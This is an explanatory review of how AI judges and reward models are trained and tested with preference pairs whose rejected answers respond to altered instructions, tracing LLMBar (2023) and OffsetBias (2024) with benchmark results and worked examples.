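# Training AI judges on answers to altered instructions

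## What an AI judge learns from, and why the wrong answers must be hard to spot

An AI judge is a language model that reads an instruction and one or more answers to it, then picks the better answer or scores each one. Most judges write out some reasoning before the verdict. Developers turned to them because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on open requests such as "explain this contract to me". *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes three main uses today: comparing models, supplying the reward signal in reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score), and filtering machine-written training data. If a judge gives high marks to the wrong thing during training, the model being trained learns to produce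 more of it.

A reward model does a narrower version of the same job: it gives an answer a number, usually without any explanation. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction. Developers copy a language model, replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score, and train the result on examples of better and worse answers. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to instruction x. The probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ is then

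P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is better than the other. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training raises the probability of the better answer in each example. Because only the difference in scores matters, the judge can learn to rely on any feature that reliably separates good answers from bad ones in the training data, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

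### Preference pairs and what they cost

Judges and reward models both learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is an instruction with two answers, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and one labelled worse (the rejected answer). A reward model trains on the pair directly. If a judge reasons in writing, developers can have it write several verdicts, keep one that matches the label, and train the judge on that verdict.

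Traditionally, people supply the labels. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to look for an alternative. Human labels are expensive, especially in coding and mathematics, where annotators have to be experts. They also become outdated as newer models write better answers with different faults, so comparisons of older models' answers teach a judge distinctions that matter less and less.

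People also disagree about which answer is better. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* that annotators agreed with each other only 66% and 63% of the time in two widely used sets of human preferences, compared with 50% by chance. Many of those labels reflect annotators' tastes, such as a liking for longer answers, and a judge trained on them learns those tastes.

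### When polish gives the answer away

To train an AI judge without human labels, a developer needs answers that are known in advance to be worse. But the easy ways of getting them produce answers that also look worse.

In an invented example, the instruction is "Explain to a six-year-old, in two sentences, why the sky is blue." The chosen answer is "Sunlight is made of many colours mixed together. When it comes down through the air, the blue part bounces around the most, so blue light reaches you from all over the sky." The rejected answer is "sky blue becuase light. and air it do that". The choice is obvious even without seeing the instruction. A judge could train on a hundred thousand pairs like this one and get every label right by checking spelling and sentence length, without ever using the instruction.

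Real data sets have a milder form of the same defect. Builders of test sets have often taken the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can then succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In their example about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy made false by changing "superposition" to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the false answer.

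That reward model is old, but newer judges still have the same weakness. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models as judges on pairs in which the correct answer was plain and the wrong one was longer and nicely formatted. Kimi-K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, picked the correct answer 83.6% of the time. Mistral-Small-24B did so only 29.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The average over all 21 models was 65%.

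Judges have a second shortcut, position bias, which doesn't depend on any difference in writing. A judge with this bias favours an answer because it comes first or second in the input. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, found that Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model used as a judge, changed its verdict on 21.9% of items when the answers swapped places. A reward model that scored each answer separately changed its verdict on 0.2%.

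Shuffling the order of the answers in training partly corrects position bias. In testing, researchers often report position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders. A judge that guesses independently in each order scores 25% on this measure, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero, so a score near 50% is better than chance. Shuffling does not stop a judge from preferring polished answers, which can only be corrected by changing the rejected answers themselves.

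### A good answer to a different question

The method at issue here makes the rejected answer good, but good for something the user did not ask. It has three steps:

1. Start from the user's request, the original instruction x, and make or find an altered instruction x′ that is related to x but asks for something else.
2. Have a capable model answer x′ as well as it can. Call the result the off-target answer.
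3. Pair the two answers under x. A normal answer to x is the chosen one, and the off-target answer is the rejected one.

In the invented example, x′ might be "Explain to a six-year-old, in two sentences, why sunsets are red." A good reply would be "Sunlight is made of many colours mixed together. In the evening it has to cross much more air, so most of the blue gets lost on the way and the red is left for you to see." This reply is fluent, true, the right length and pitched at the right age. Someone who saw it beside the chosen answer, without the instruction, could not decide between them, so they have to read x to label the pair correctly.

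Wang and colleagues used this recipe at Meta to train a judge without human preference labels, and Zeng and colleagues had used related instructions a year earlier to test judges. The appeal in both cases is that the way the pair is built determines the label, because an answer written for x′ should be a worse answer to x. This holds only if x and x′ ask for different things. If the altered instruction were "Why does a clear sky look blue? Keep it simple", the supposedly wrong answer might well be right, and the pair would teach the judge something false. If it were a question about income tax, the label would be safe, but the judge could identify the wrong answer by its topic alone. Most of the practical difficulty is in writing an altered instruction that is close enough to x to make the wrong answer hard to spot, but different enough that the answer is still wrong.

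There are two main alternatives. Direct corruption means asking a model to write a bad or subtly wrong answer to x itself. Sampling natural mistakes means collecting many attempts at a question with a checkable solution, then pairing a correct attempt with an incorrect one. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*.

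### The tests, and how judges do on them now

Researchers compare judges on collections of preference pairs whose labels they trust. Five of these collections supply most of the evidence about altered instructions:

- RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 pairs in four categories: Chat (ordinary conversation), Chat Hard (trick questions and subtly different instructions), Safety (refusing dangerous requests, but not harmless ones that sound similar) and Reasoning (correct against faulty code and mathematics).
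- MT-Bench (2023) measures how often a judge sides with human voters who compared chatbots' answers in multi-turn conversations.
- RM-Bench (2024) sets correct answers against subtly wrong ones and varies length and formatting separately, so that the wrong answer is sometimes the better dressed.
- *JudgeBench* (2024) draws hard questions from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and pairs a correct with an incorrect answer from the same strong model, which removes differences of house style.
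- FollowBenchEval (2025), which Saha and colleagues built, has 205 pairs in which one answer meets every constraint in the instruction, such as a word limit, and the other does not.

Scores from 2023 and 2024 on these tests are still useful for comparing training methods that started from the same model, but they are a poor guide to what judges can do today. On JudgeBench, for example, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing and reward models reached 59 to 64%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

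The table compares early results with two measurements from autumn 2026. Nandakishore tested Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a small open reward model, and Cao and colleagues tested Kimi-K3. The table also includes *RewardBench 2*, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built when the original RewardBench had become too easy. In the new version, the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

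| Test | Early score (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, October 2026 (%) | Kimi-K3, September 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.0 (best open reward model, 2024) | 97.6 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 (best model, 2025) | 87.6 (without one category) | 94.4 (as pairs, so guessing yields 50) |
| RM-Bench | 70.1 (a leading reward model, 2024) | 92.3 | 83.6 (one hard style pairing only) |
| JudgeBench | 59–64 (reward models, 2024) | 76.4 | 93.5 |
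| MT-Bench | 79.1 (GPT-4, 2024) | – | 72.8 |

The columns are not exactly comparable. Nandakishore scored judges on 70% of each test and Cao and colleagues on a quarter, which for JudgeBench is only about 150 pairs. The 2024 figure for RewardBench also counts some older test sets that later scores leave out. Neither comparison includes the strongest closed models, so these numbers are best read as a lower bound on what judges can do. Still, RewardBench scores have little room left to rise, and good judges now do well on JudgeBench, which most judges failed two years ago. The small reward model is ahead on RewardBench but 17 points behind on JudgeBench. This is roughly what one would expect if a model can spot an error in a hard solution only when it could have solved the problem itself.

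The exception is MT-Bench, where scores appear to have declined since 2024. That decline means little, because GPT-4's 79.1 comes from a different selection of votes. In the 2026 data, Google's older Gemma-3-27B agreed with the human voters 73.6% of the time, slightly more often than Kimi-K3, but it got only 66.9% of the JudgeBench pairs right, against Kimi-K3's 93.5%. Agreement with these voters seems to have little to do with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a gain or loss of a point on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a judge has become better or worse.

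High scores elsewhere also call for caution, because they may not predict how much a judge helps when developers use it to train models or select answers (You et al.). One reason is that a reward model can do much worse than its test score suggests when it is built on a different model family from the model being trained (Malik et al.).

RewardBench 2 uses altered instructions in its Focus category. Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly rewrite users' requests, then used the resulting off-topic answers as the wrong ones. In 2025 the leading reward model got 98.4% of these items right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model working as a judge, got 80.5%. Detecting answers to the wrong request was thus nearly a solved problem for specialised reward models, but not for every capable model used as a judge.

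Of the six categories, the same leading reward model scored lowest, at 66.3%, on checking whether answers follow precise instructions, such as "answer without the letter u". FollowBenchEval and the newer IF-RewardBench test the same skill. On IF-RewardBench, Kimi-K3 reached 73.8% in September 2026, and Cao and colleagues' 21 judges averaged 54.7%.

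## 2023: related instructions used to test judges

A reward model that ignores the instruction should fail when the answers to two similar instructions are swapped. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot with a reward model). They searched four existing data sets for pairs of instructions that were similar but not equivalent. For example, one instruction asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and its partner asks for those in additive models. "Cyan, magenta and yellow" is right for the first but wrong for the second, whose answer is red, green and blue.

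Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, gave the right answer the higher score only 53.6% of the time. Three of the researchers, voting on a sample of 100 items, got 82.8%. The reward models had trained on human preferences from the same data sets, so they had learned very little from ordinary preference data about matching an answer to its question. Some of the items were probably unfair because a program chose them. In one, both instructions are tweets saying that EJ Manuel will be the first quarterback picked, and a paraphrase of either tweet nearly fits the other.

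### Pairs with an objective right answer

In October 2023, Zeng and colleagues released LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers that they had checked by hand. They distrusted ordinary preference data because annotators often disagreed about which answer was better. In one pair they threw out, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question. The answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the original data set recorded the lunch question as better. A judge that prefers the meeting question has made no mistake, so a test full of such pairs can't separate good judges from bad ones.

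In every LLMBar pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. To check the labels, the team gave 80 randomly chosen pairs to two of the paper's authors who had not helped to write the set, and they agreed on 94%. Strangers might have agreed somewhat less, since these two were colleagues with a shared idea of what following an instruction means, but agreement on ordinary preference data had been only 63 to 66%.

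The Natural set has 100 pairs, taken from existing preference data and heavily edited. The other 319 pairs form the Adversarial set, in which the wrong answer tends to look better than the right one. In two of its parts, Neighbor (134 pairs) and GPTInst (92), the wrong answers were written for related instructions. GPTOut (47) uses direct corruption, and the team wrote the last 46 pairs themselves.

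### Neighbor: the closest instruction that is not too close

For Neighbor, the team took an instruction x from one of three public collections of chatbot training data (Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT) and searched the same collection for a related instruction x′:

x′ = argmax sim(x, x″), over all x″ in D with sim(x, x″) < ε.

D is the collection, and x″ is a candidate instruction in it. An embedding model called INSTRUCTOR turns every instruction into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Sim is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. The threshold ε excludes candidates that are too similar, and "argmax" picks the most similar of the rest.

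Suppose the similarity limit ε is 0.85 and the collection holds three candidates, with similarities to x of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30. The search excludes the candidate at 0.95, which is probably a rewording of x, and returns the one at 0.80. Without the limit, it would return the rewording, whose answer would also be right for x.

The threshold is a simple check of whether x and x′ ask for different things. It is rough because it measures how similar the two questions are, while the label depends on whether they can share an answer.

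In each Neighbor pair, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B wrote the right answer to x. The off-target answer was already in the collection and came from a stronger OpenAI model or, in OpenAssistant, from a person. The wrong answer is therefore often better written than the right one, which may be short or clumsy. A judge that picks the more polished answer gets these pairs wrong, though that approach could work on most preference data.

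This arrangement is good for a test but would be risky as training data, because a judge could learn the opposite shortcut and prefer the clumsier answer.

### Throwing out the easy pairs, and checking the rest

Zeng and colleagues then applied a difficulty filter to discard pairs that existing judges already got right. They ran four judges built on ChatGPT on each candidate pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair, and dropped the pair if more than half of the verdicts were right.

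This filter also keeps mislabeled pairs. If the off-target answer happens to be right for x, or the supposedly right answer is wrong, a competent judge will disagree with the label, and the filter will mistake the pair for a hard one. So the team read the pairs that remained, corrected the errors they could and discarded the pairs they couldn't fix.

In one of the corrected pairs, the original instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The search found "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?", whose stored answer explains the general formula, 6s². LLaMA-7B answered the original instruction with "144", but the correct figure is 6 × 4² = 96. The pair initially had a wrong number as its chosen answer and a correct formula as its rejected one, so judges had good reason to prefer the formula. The team changed 144 to 96 by hand. In the finished pair, the chosen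 answer is just "96", and the rejected answer is a fluent explanation that never gives a number.

Checking pairs by hand is practical for a few hundred, but anyone who wants tens of thousands for training has to trust the method used to construct them or have another model check them.

### GPTInst: a model writes the altered instruction

Retrieval works only if the collection happens to contain a close relative of x. For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote x′ instead, under a prompt with three conditions:

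- The new request must be closely related to x, but different from it.
- A correct answer to the new request must look as much as possible like a correct answer to x.
- That answer must nevertheless be wrong for x.

ChatGPT then answered x′, and the filter and the manual check followed as before. OffsetBias reused this prompt for training data in 2024. The prompt describes a good wrong answer much more directly than a similarity score does. But GPT-4 had to judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, and it didn't always succeed.

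In one finished pair, the user asks what the phrase "smaller fish to fry" means, and GPT-4 changed "smaller" to "bigger". The chosen answer says that the phrase refers to dealing with small or simple tasks first, while the off-target answer correctly explains the familiar idiom as having more important things to do. A judge that overlooks the word "smaller" will probably pick the off-target answer. The label is debatable, because a user who types "smaller fish to fry" may well have misremembered the idiom, in which case the off-target answer would be more helpful.

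In another alteration, GPT-4 turned a question about why we feel remorse when we perceive our actions as immoral into one about why we feel guilt when we believe our behavior is unethical. Almost every important word changed, but the meaning hardly did, so a good answer to the original would also be a good answer to the new version.

GPT-4 also altered a riddle so that it had no solution. In the original, the speaker, at 14, was twice as old as a sister who is now 14, so the speaker is now 21. In GPT-4's version, the speaker, at 14, was half as old as a brother who is now 14. This is impossible, because the brother was already 28 then. An answer to the altered riddle can still be wrong for the original, but it can't be a good answer to the altered one.

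Most of GPT-4's alterations swapped one phrase for a related one. For example, starting a conversation with a stranger became ending one, and access to healthcare became access to education. Zeng and colleagues found them less varied than the retrieved instructions. That matters little in a test of 92 pairs, but a judge trained on thousands of such pairs might learn to look for a swapped phrase and miss other ways of answering the wrong question. Almost every x′ that ChatGPT wrote was unusable.

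### GPTOut: asking for a bad answer directly

The GPTOut pairs have no altered instruction. GPT-4 received the original instruction x and had to write an answer that seemed right but gave no real help. It usually wrote either a correct answer or an obviously bad one. Asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, it replied that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Filtering and hand selection left 47 pairs for LLMBar. In one of them, GPT-4 answers "Nickname" to a user who wants a nickname.

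This was evidence in favour of altered instructions, at least with the models of 2023. They let a model do its best on a different question, so nobody has to ask it to do badly on purpose. Newer models may be better at subtle sabotage, so GPT-4's failure rate in 2023 is weak evidence against direct corruption today.

### How judges did

The table gives accuracy averaged over both orders of presentation, so guessing scores 50%. With the plain prompt, a judge names the better answer without explaining its choice.

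| Judge | Natural (%) | Neighbor (%) | GPTInst (%) | GPTOut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| PaLM 2 (Google), plain prompt | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat (Meta), plain prompt | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 |
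| Reward model trained on AI labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 |

The best prompt for GPT-4 added three things to the plain prompt. The first was a set of rules telling the judge to put following the instruction ahead of everything else and to fault an answer that contained more or less than the user asked for. The other two had GPT-4 write up to three questions that a good answer to the particular instruction should satisfy, and then write its own answer for comparison. The rules alone account for most of the gain, raising GPT-4 from 64.2% to 78.7% on Neighbor and from 76.6% to 86.4% on GPTInst. This suggests that under the plain prompt, GPT-4 often detected the mismatch between answer and instruction but did not treat it as decisive.

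With the rules in place, having GPT-4 reason in writing before its verdict lowered its score slightly, to 75.0% on Neighbor and 83.2% on GPTInst. The team observed that in its reasoning, GPT-4 often favoured the more polished answer even more strongly.

ChatGPT scored 17.9% on Neighbor partly because the filter kept the pairs that ChatGPT got wrong. But LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and the two reward models, which weren't used in the filtering, also did far worse than chance on both Neighbor and GPTInst, presumably because they rated the same polished answers higher.

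The filter also makes high scores a little less trustworthy. A judge that always gave the opposite of ChatGPT's verdict would have scored 82.1% on Neighbor, close to GPT-4's best score, without reading the instructions any more carefully than ChatGPT. The Natural set guards against this, because the same judge would score only 21% there.

Weak judges scored much lower on off-target answers than on direct corruptions. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, for instance, scored 19.0% on Neighbor and 55.3% on GPTOut. GPT-4 with its best prompt did better on Neighbor, with 85.4% against 72.3% on GPTOut. An off-target answer may be easy to catch once a judge compares it with the request, while catching a poor answer to the right request may take some knowledge of the subject or some taste. But GPTOut is small, and the 13-point gap amounts to about six pairs.

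### Changing the instruction and keeping the answers

Zeng and colleagues ran two smaller experiments in which the answers came first. In one, they took a weak model's answer and a better-written answer to the same instruction. A program then searched for a constraint that only the weak answer satisfied, such as having exactly five sentences or not containing the letter "f". They added this constraint to the instruction and stated that it mattered more than quality. GPT-4 got 46.6% of the 89 pairs right with the rules in its prompt, and 55.6% with its best prompt. Judges have remained weak at checking precise constraints, as the RewardBench 2 and IF-RewardBench scores show.

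In the other experiment, the team took pairs with one helpful and one unhelpful answer and added a prefix to the instruction asking for an unhelpful response. The answers stayed the same, so the unhelpful one became the correct choice. Before the change, with the rules in their prompts, GPT-4 judged 100% of the pairs correctly and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat 99.2%. After it, GPT-4 scored 97.5% and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat 5.9%. The weaker model was evidently choosing the more helpful answer whatever the instruction said, which was enough for an almost perfect score on the original pairs.

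### LLMBar after 2023

Many more judges were tested on LLMBar's pairs through RewardBench, which included them in its Chat Hard category. Researchers have since begun to treat the pairs as fairly easy. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen newer models on LLMBar's Adversarial set. They described the differences in quality between its answers as coarse-grained, and compared the results with those from the easier half of their own test rather than the harder half, where one model writes all the answers.

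Some later work also tells the judge what to look for. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a marking guide, written for the Neighbor pairs, that requires the judge to penalise an answer that solves a neighbouring task. A judge with this guide can do well by applying the check it was given, so its score is weaker evidence of whether it would notice the problem unaided.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for errors in RewardBench and six other benchmarks. They collected the verdicts of 114 models and flagged items on which more capable models were less likely to agree with the official label. They list topic-fit rules as one cause of bad labels. These rules count an answer as correct because it matches the topic, even when the other answer is better. Labels based on how a pair was built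 are open to this error, which LLMBar's manual check was meant to catch.

Small judges still struggle with the Adversarial set. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) trained judges from two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, first on a large set of example judgements and then on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. These judges averaged 59.6% and 57.1% over the four adversarial parts, compared with the 73.1% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with a plain prompt. A different way of training on Arena votes, which put more weight on verdicts that the judge's internal activity marked as unreliable, raised the scores to 65.0% and 70.2%, still below GPT-4's score despite the use of more than 30,000 human comparisons.

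## July 2024: OffsetBias turns the test into training data

LLMBar had shown that most judges of 2023 preferred a polished answer that addressed the wrong question over one that followed the instruction. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), at the research arm of the South Korean games company NCSOFT, then trained a judge on such pairs.

They began with judges' mistakes. They ran six judges, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4, on LLMBar and other tests, and read the pairs that the judges got wrong. When some feature of the wrong answers seemed to have attracted the judges, they found or wrote more pairs with that feature, and counted it as a bias only if most judges did worse on them. Bullet points, a friendly tone and wording borrowed from the instruction all failed this test. Six biases passed it:

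- **Length:** the judge prefers the longer answer.
- **Concreteness:** the judge prefers figures, technical terms and cited studies. Asked whether exercise is good for mental health, several judges chose an answer that cited a study and promised a cure over a plain and accurate one.
- **Empty reference:** the user forgot to include a text, and the judge prefers an answer that invents it. In an example from NCSOFT's *OffsetBias* code repository, the whole instruction is "explain like im 5". The right answer asks what to explain, and the wrong one describes a cancer treatment tested on mice.
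- **Content continuation:** the judge prefers an answer that carries on the user's text instead of doing what the user asked with it.
- **Nested instruction:** the user's text contains a question, and the judge prefers an answer to that question over one to the actual request.
- **Familiar knowledge:** the judge prefers a well-known saying or fact to what the user asked for, as with LLMBar's "smaller fish to fry".

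In the last four, the wrong answer, like an off-target answer, would suit some other request. Park and colleagues wrote or edited 80 pairs to illustrate the six biases and released them as a test called EvalBiasBench.

### Asking for errors instead of biases

To create training data, Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but the answers weren't of the right difficulty. They got better results by asking for a particular kind of error and letting GPT-4 write in its usual style, which tended to be long and detailed anyway. They took instructions from four public data sets and produced wrong answers by two methods.

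The off-topic response method uses altered instructions:

1. GPT-4 reads the original instruction x and writes a similar one, x′, using the prompt behind LLMBar's GPTInst pairs.
2. GPT-4 then reads both instructions and says, yes or no, whether they ask the same thing. A yes rules the pair out.
3. The chosen answer to x comes from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, or from the data set's own reference answers.
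4. GPT-4 answers x′, and its answer becomes the rejected answer to x.

In one finished pair, x asks for ten things people can do to conserve energy, and x′ asks for ten ways for households to use less water. The chosen answer is a bare list of fewer than 60 words. GPT-4's list about water is more than four times as long, with a heading and an explanation for each item. A judge biased toward length or detail will pick the water list. Both lists recommend shorter showers, but most of the longer one doesn't help a user who wants to save energy.

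The yes/no question in the second step checks whether the two instructions are distinct. It improves on LLMBar's similarity threshold because a model that reads both instructions can detect when nearly identical sentences ask for different things, or when differently worded ones ask for the same thing. GPT-4's rewording of a question about remorse as one about guilt, which LLMBar mistakenly included, should fail this check.

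But like the threshold, the check ignores the answers. Suppose x asks for a tip for saving energy and x′ asks for a tip for saving energy in the kitchen. The pair passes because the requests differ, but a good kitchen tip is also a good answer to x. A safer check would show GPT-4 x with the off-target answer and ask whether the answer is correct. Park and colleagues ran that check only in their second method.

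This second method, the erroneous response method, is a form of direct corruption. GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote a wrong answer to the original instruction, x, with more guidance than GPT-4 had received for LLMBar's GPTOut pairs. Each prompt specified one of five faults: a false fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant material, a missing essential part, or a drift away from the request. It also included an example and told the model to explain its plan before writing. One answer gave sensible steps for opening an online store, except that it told the user to get a physical shop first. GPT-4 then checked each answer against the instruction, and Park and colleagues removed any that turned out to be correct. The chosen answers were the data sets' reference answers.

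The two methods overlap a little. In the example for drifting away from the request, the user asks for a description of a type of bird, and the wrong answer describes birds in general. That would be a good answer to a different, unwritten question.

### The difficulty filter

GPT-3.5 and an 8B judge trained on existing preference data then judged the candidate pairs, and Park and colleagues discarded those that both got right. Together with the earlier checks, this reduced roughly 21,000 candidates to 8,504 pairs, of which 3,062 were off-topic and 5,442 erroneous.

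OffsetBias's filter, like LLMBar's, tends to keep pairs with wrong labels. Park and colleagues replaced LLMBar's manual check with yes/no answers from GPT-4, and for the off-topic pairs they asked GPT-4 only about the instructions.

### What the pairs taught an 8B judge

Park and colleagues trained two judges from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained the first on about 268,000 existing judgements, including about 72,000 pairs; the rest were scores for single answers. They trained the second on the same data plus the 8,504 new pairs, roughly a tenth of all its pairs. Both judges name the better answer without explaining the choice.

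The table gives their accuracy on the parts of LLMBar, averaged over both orders of presentation. GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Part of LLMBar | Llama 3 8B, untrained as a judge (%) | Existing data (%) | Existing data and OffsetBias (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 75.0 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 96.5 |
| Neighbor | 32.1 | 64.2 | 81.0 | 79.1 |
| GPTInst | 44.0 | 73.4 | 91.8 | 86.4 |
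| GPTOut | 55.3 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 74.5 |
| Manual | 47.8 | 57.6 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

The new pairs added 17 points on Neighbor and 18 on GPTInst, enough for an 8B judge to overtake GPT-4o on both. But training on existing data had already doubled the Neighbor score. Part of that earlier gain may have come from the training prompt, which was taken from LLMBar and included its rule that following the instruction comes first.

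On GPTOut, accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%, or one more correct verdict out of 94. The small gain is surprising because most of the new training pairs were direct corruptions, as are the examples in GPTOut. A likely explanation is that GPTOut depends more on knowledge, which a few thousand pairs can't supply to an 8B model.

The judge also became more consistent. Averaged over LLMBar, MT-Bench and an older test called HHH Alignment, it gave the same verdict in both orders of the two answers on 89.0% of pairs, up from 79.5% without the new data. GPT-4o did so on 85.9%.

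On EvalBiasBench, the judge's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 85.0%. The largest gain was on empty references, from 34.6% to 92.3%. The untrained model had scored 61.5% there, so existing preference data had made this bias worse. On nested instructions, the judge reached only 50.0%, no better than guessing, while GPT-4o scored 91.7%. So a judge can learn to reject an answer to a different instruction and still be misled when that instruction appears inside the user's own text. These figures are rough because each bias has only 12 to 17 pairs.

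### Which pairs did the work

To see what each kind of pair contributed, Park and colleagues retrained the judge with one kind left out. They tested it on LLMBar, MT-Bench and HHH Alignment, which has 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table's scores for existing data alone are averages of the scores for each part of a test, weighted by the part's size.

| Training data | LLMBar (%) | HHH Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
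|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data only | 69.1 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Existing data, off-topic and erroneous pairs | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |
| Same, without the off-topic pairs | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| Same, without the erroneous pairs | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |
| Both kinds, but each pair in one order only | 76.4 | 88.5 | 78.7 |

Without the off-topic pairs, the LLMBar score drops by 14 points, slightly below the score of the judge with no new data, while the other two scores hardly change. Without the erroneous pairs, all three scores drop by about 3 to 5 points. Showing each pair in both orders raises the LLMBar score by 5 points and the other two by less.

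Park and colleagues attribute the large drop on LLMBar to the similarity between their off-topic pairs and the GPTInst pairs, which came from the same prompt. The judge may therefore have merely learned to recognise patterns in how GPT-4 alters instructions.

GPTInst alone can't account for the drop. Fourteen points on LLMBar are about 119 verdicts, and GPTInst has only 184. If all the extra mistakes had been on GPTInst, the judge's score there would have fallen from 92% to about 27%, far below the 73% it reached with existing data alone. So the off-topic pairs must have helped on other parts of LLMBar too, most likely on Neighbor, where the altered instructions came from a search and not from GPT-4. The skill seems to carry over to altered instructions from another source.

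The benefit of the off-topic pairs may not extend much beyond LLMBar. When they were the only addition, the judge scored 1.3 points lower on HHH Alignment and 0.9 points higher on MT-Bench than with existing data alone. Differences that small could be chance, since 1.3 points on HHH Alignment is about six verdicts. Almost all of the improvement on these two tests therefore came from the erroneous pairs, so it is little evidence in favour of altered instructions. The off-topic pairs seem to have taught the judge to notice when an answer belongs to another question, which LLMBar tests heavily and the other two tests do not.

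Another reason for caution about LLMBar is that some of its instructions come from popular training sets such as Alpaca, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Skywork-Reward*. Park and colleagues also sampled Alpaca, so their judge may have been trained on some of the test's instructions, though probably with different answers.

### The same pairs in a reward model

Park and colleagues also used the pairs to improve FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3 8B. Training it further on the new data alone could have undone its earlier training, so they trained a second reward model on 71,500 of FsfairX's original pairs plus the OffsetBias pairs, then merged its weights equally with FsfairX's.

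The merged model's score on RewardBench's Chat Hard category rose from 65.1% to 80.7%. This largely repeats the LLMBar result, because 419 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, by Lambert and colleagues' breakdown, and 226 of those are Neighbor or GPTInst pairs. The gain in Reasoning, from 86.4% to 90.6%, is better evidence of a general improvement, since those pairs contain code and mathematics. Some of that gain may come from the merging, which can help by itself.

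Accuracy on ordinary Chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%, a drop of about eight pairs. Many of the Chat pairs set a strong chatbot against a much weaker one, so the more polished answer is usually right. A reward model that gives less weight to polish would likely misjudge a few of them.

RM-Bench shows this trade more clearly because it controls style separately, and it doesn't use altered instructions. Liu and colleagues, who built it, tested both FsfairX and the OffsetBias version. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 50.2% when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, and fell from 86.5% to 84.6% when the right answer was. When both answers had the same style, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.2%. The OffsetBias version relied less on style but was hardly better at finding errors. Nearly all of the gain was in chat, and scores in mathematics and code fell by more than a point.

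### When the best writer is always wrong

In most preference data of the time, GPT-4 had written most of the chosen answers, so judges trained on it learned to favor GPT-4's long answers. Park and colleagues instead used GPT-4 to write every rejected answer in the off-topic pairs and most of those in the erroneous pairs, and took the chosen answers from weaker models and reference texts. Nvidia later reused this arrangement for its Nemotron-Cascade models.

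The reversal teaches a judge that a well-written answer can be wrong, but a judge trained only on such pairs can learn a new shortcut. In the pair about saving energy, it can find the right answer by choosing the shorter list, or by rejecting the one that opens with "Certainly!", without knowing whether the user asked about energy or water. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data, a collection of counterexamples, introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and say that it should only supplement other preference data. In a mixture where GPT-4's answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, style predicts the right answer less reliably, so training pushes the judge more towards learning from the content.

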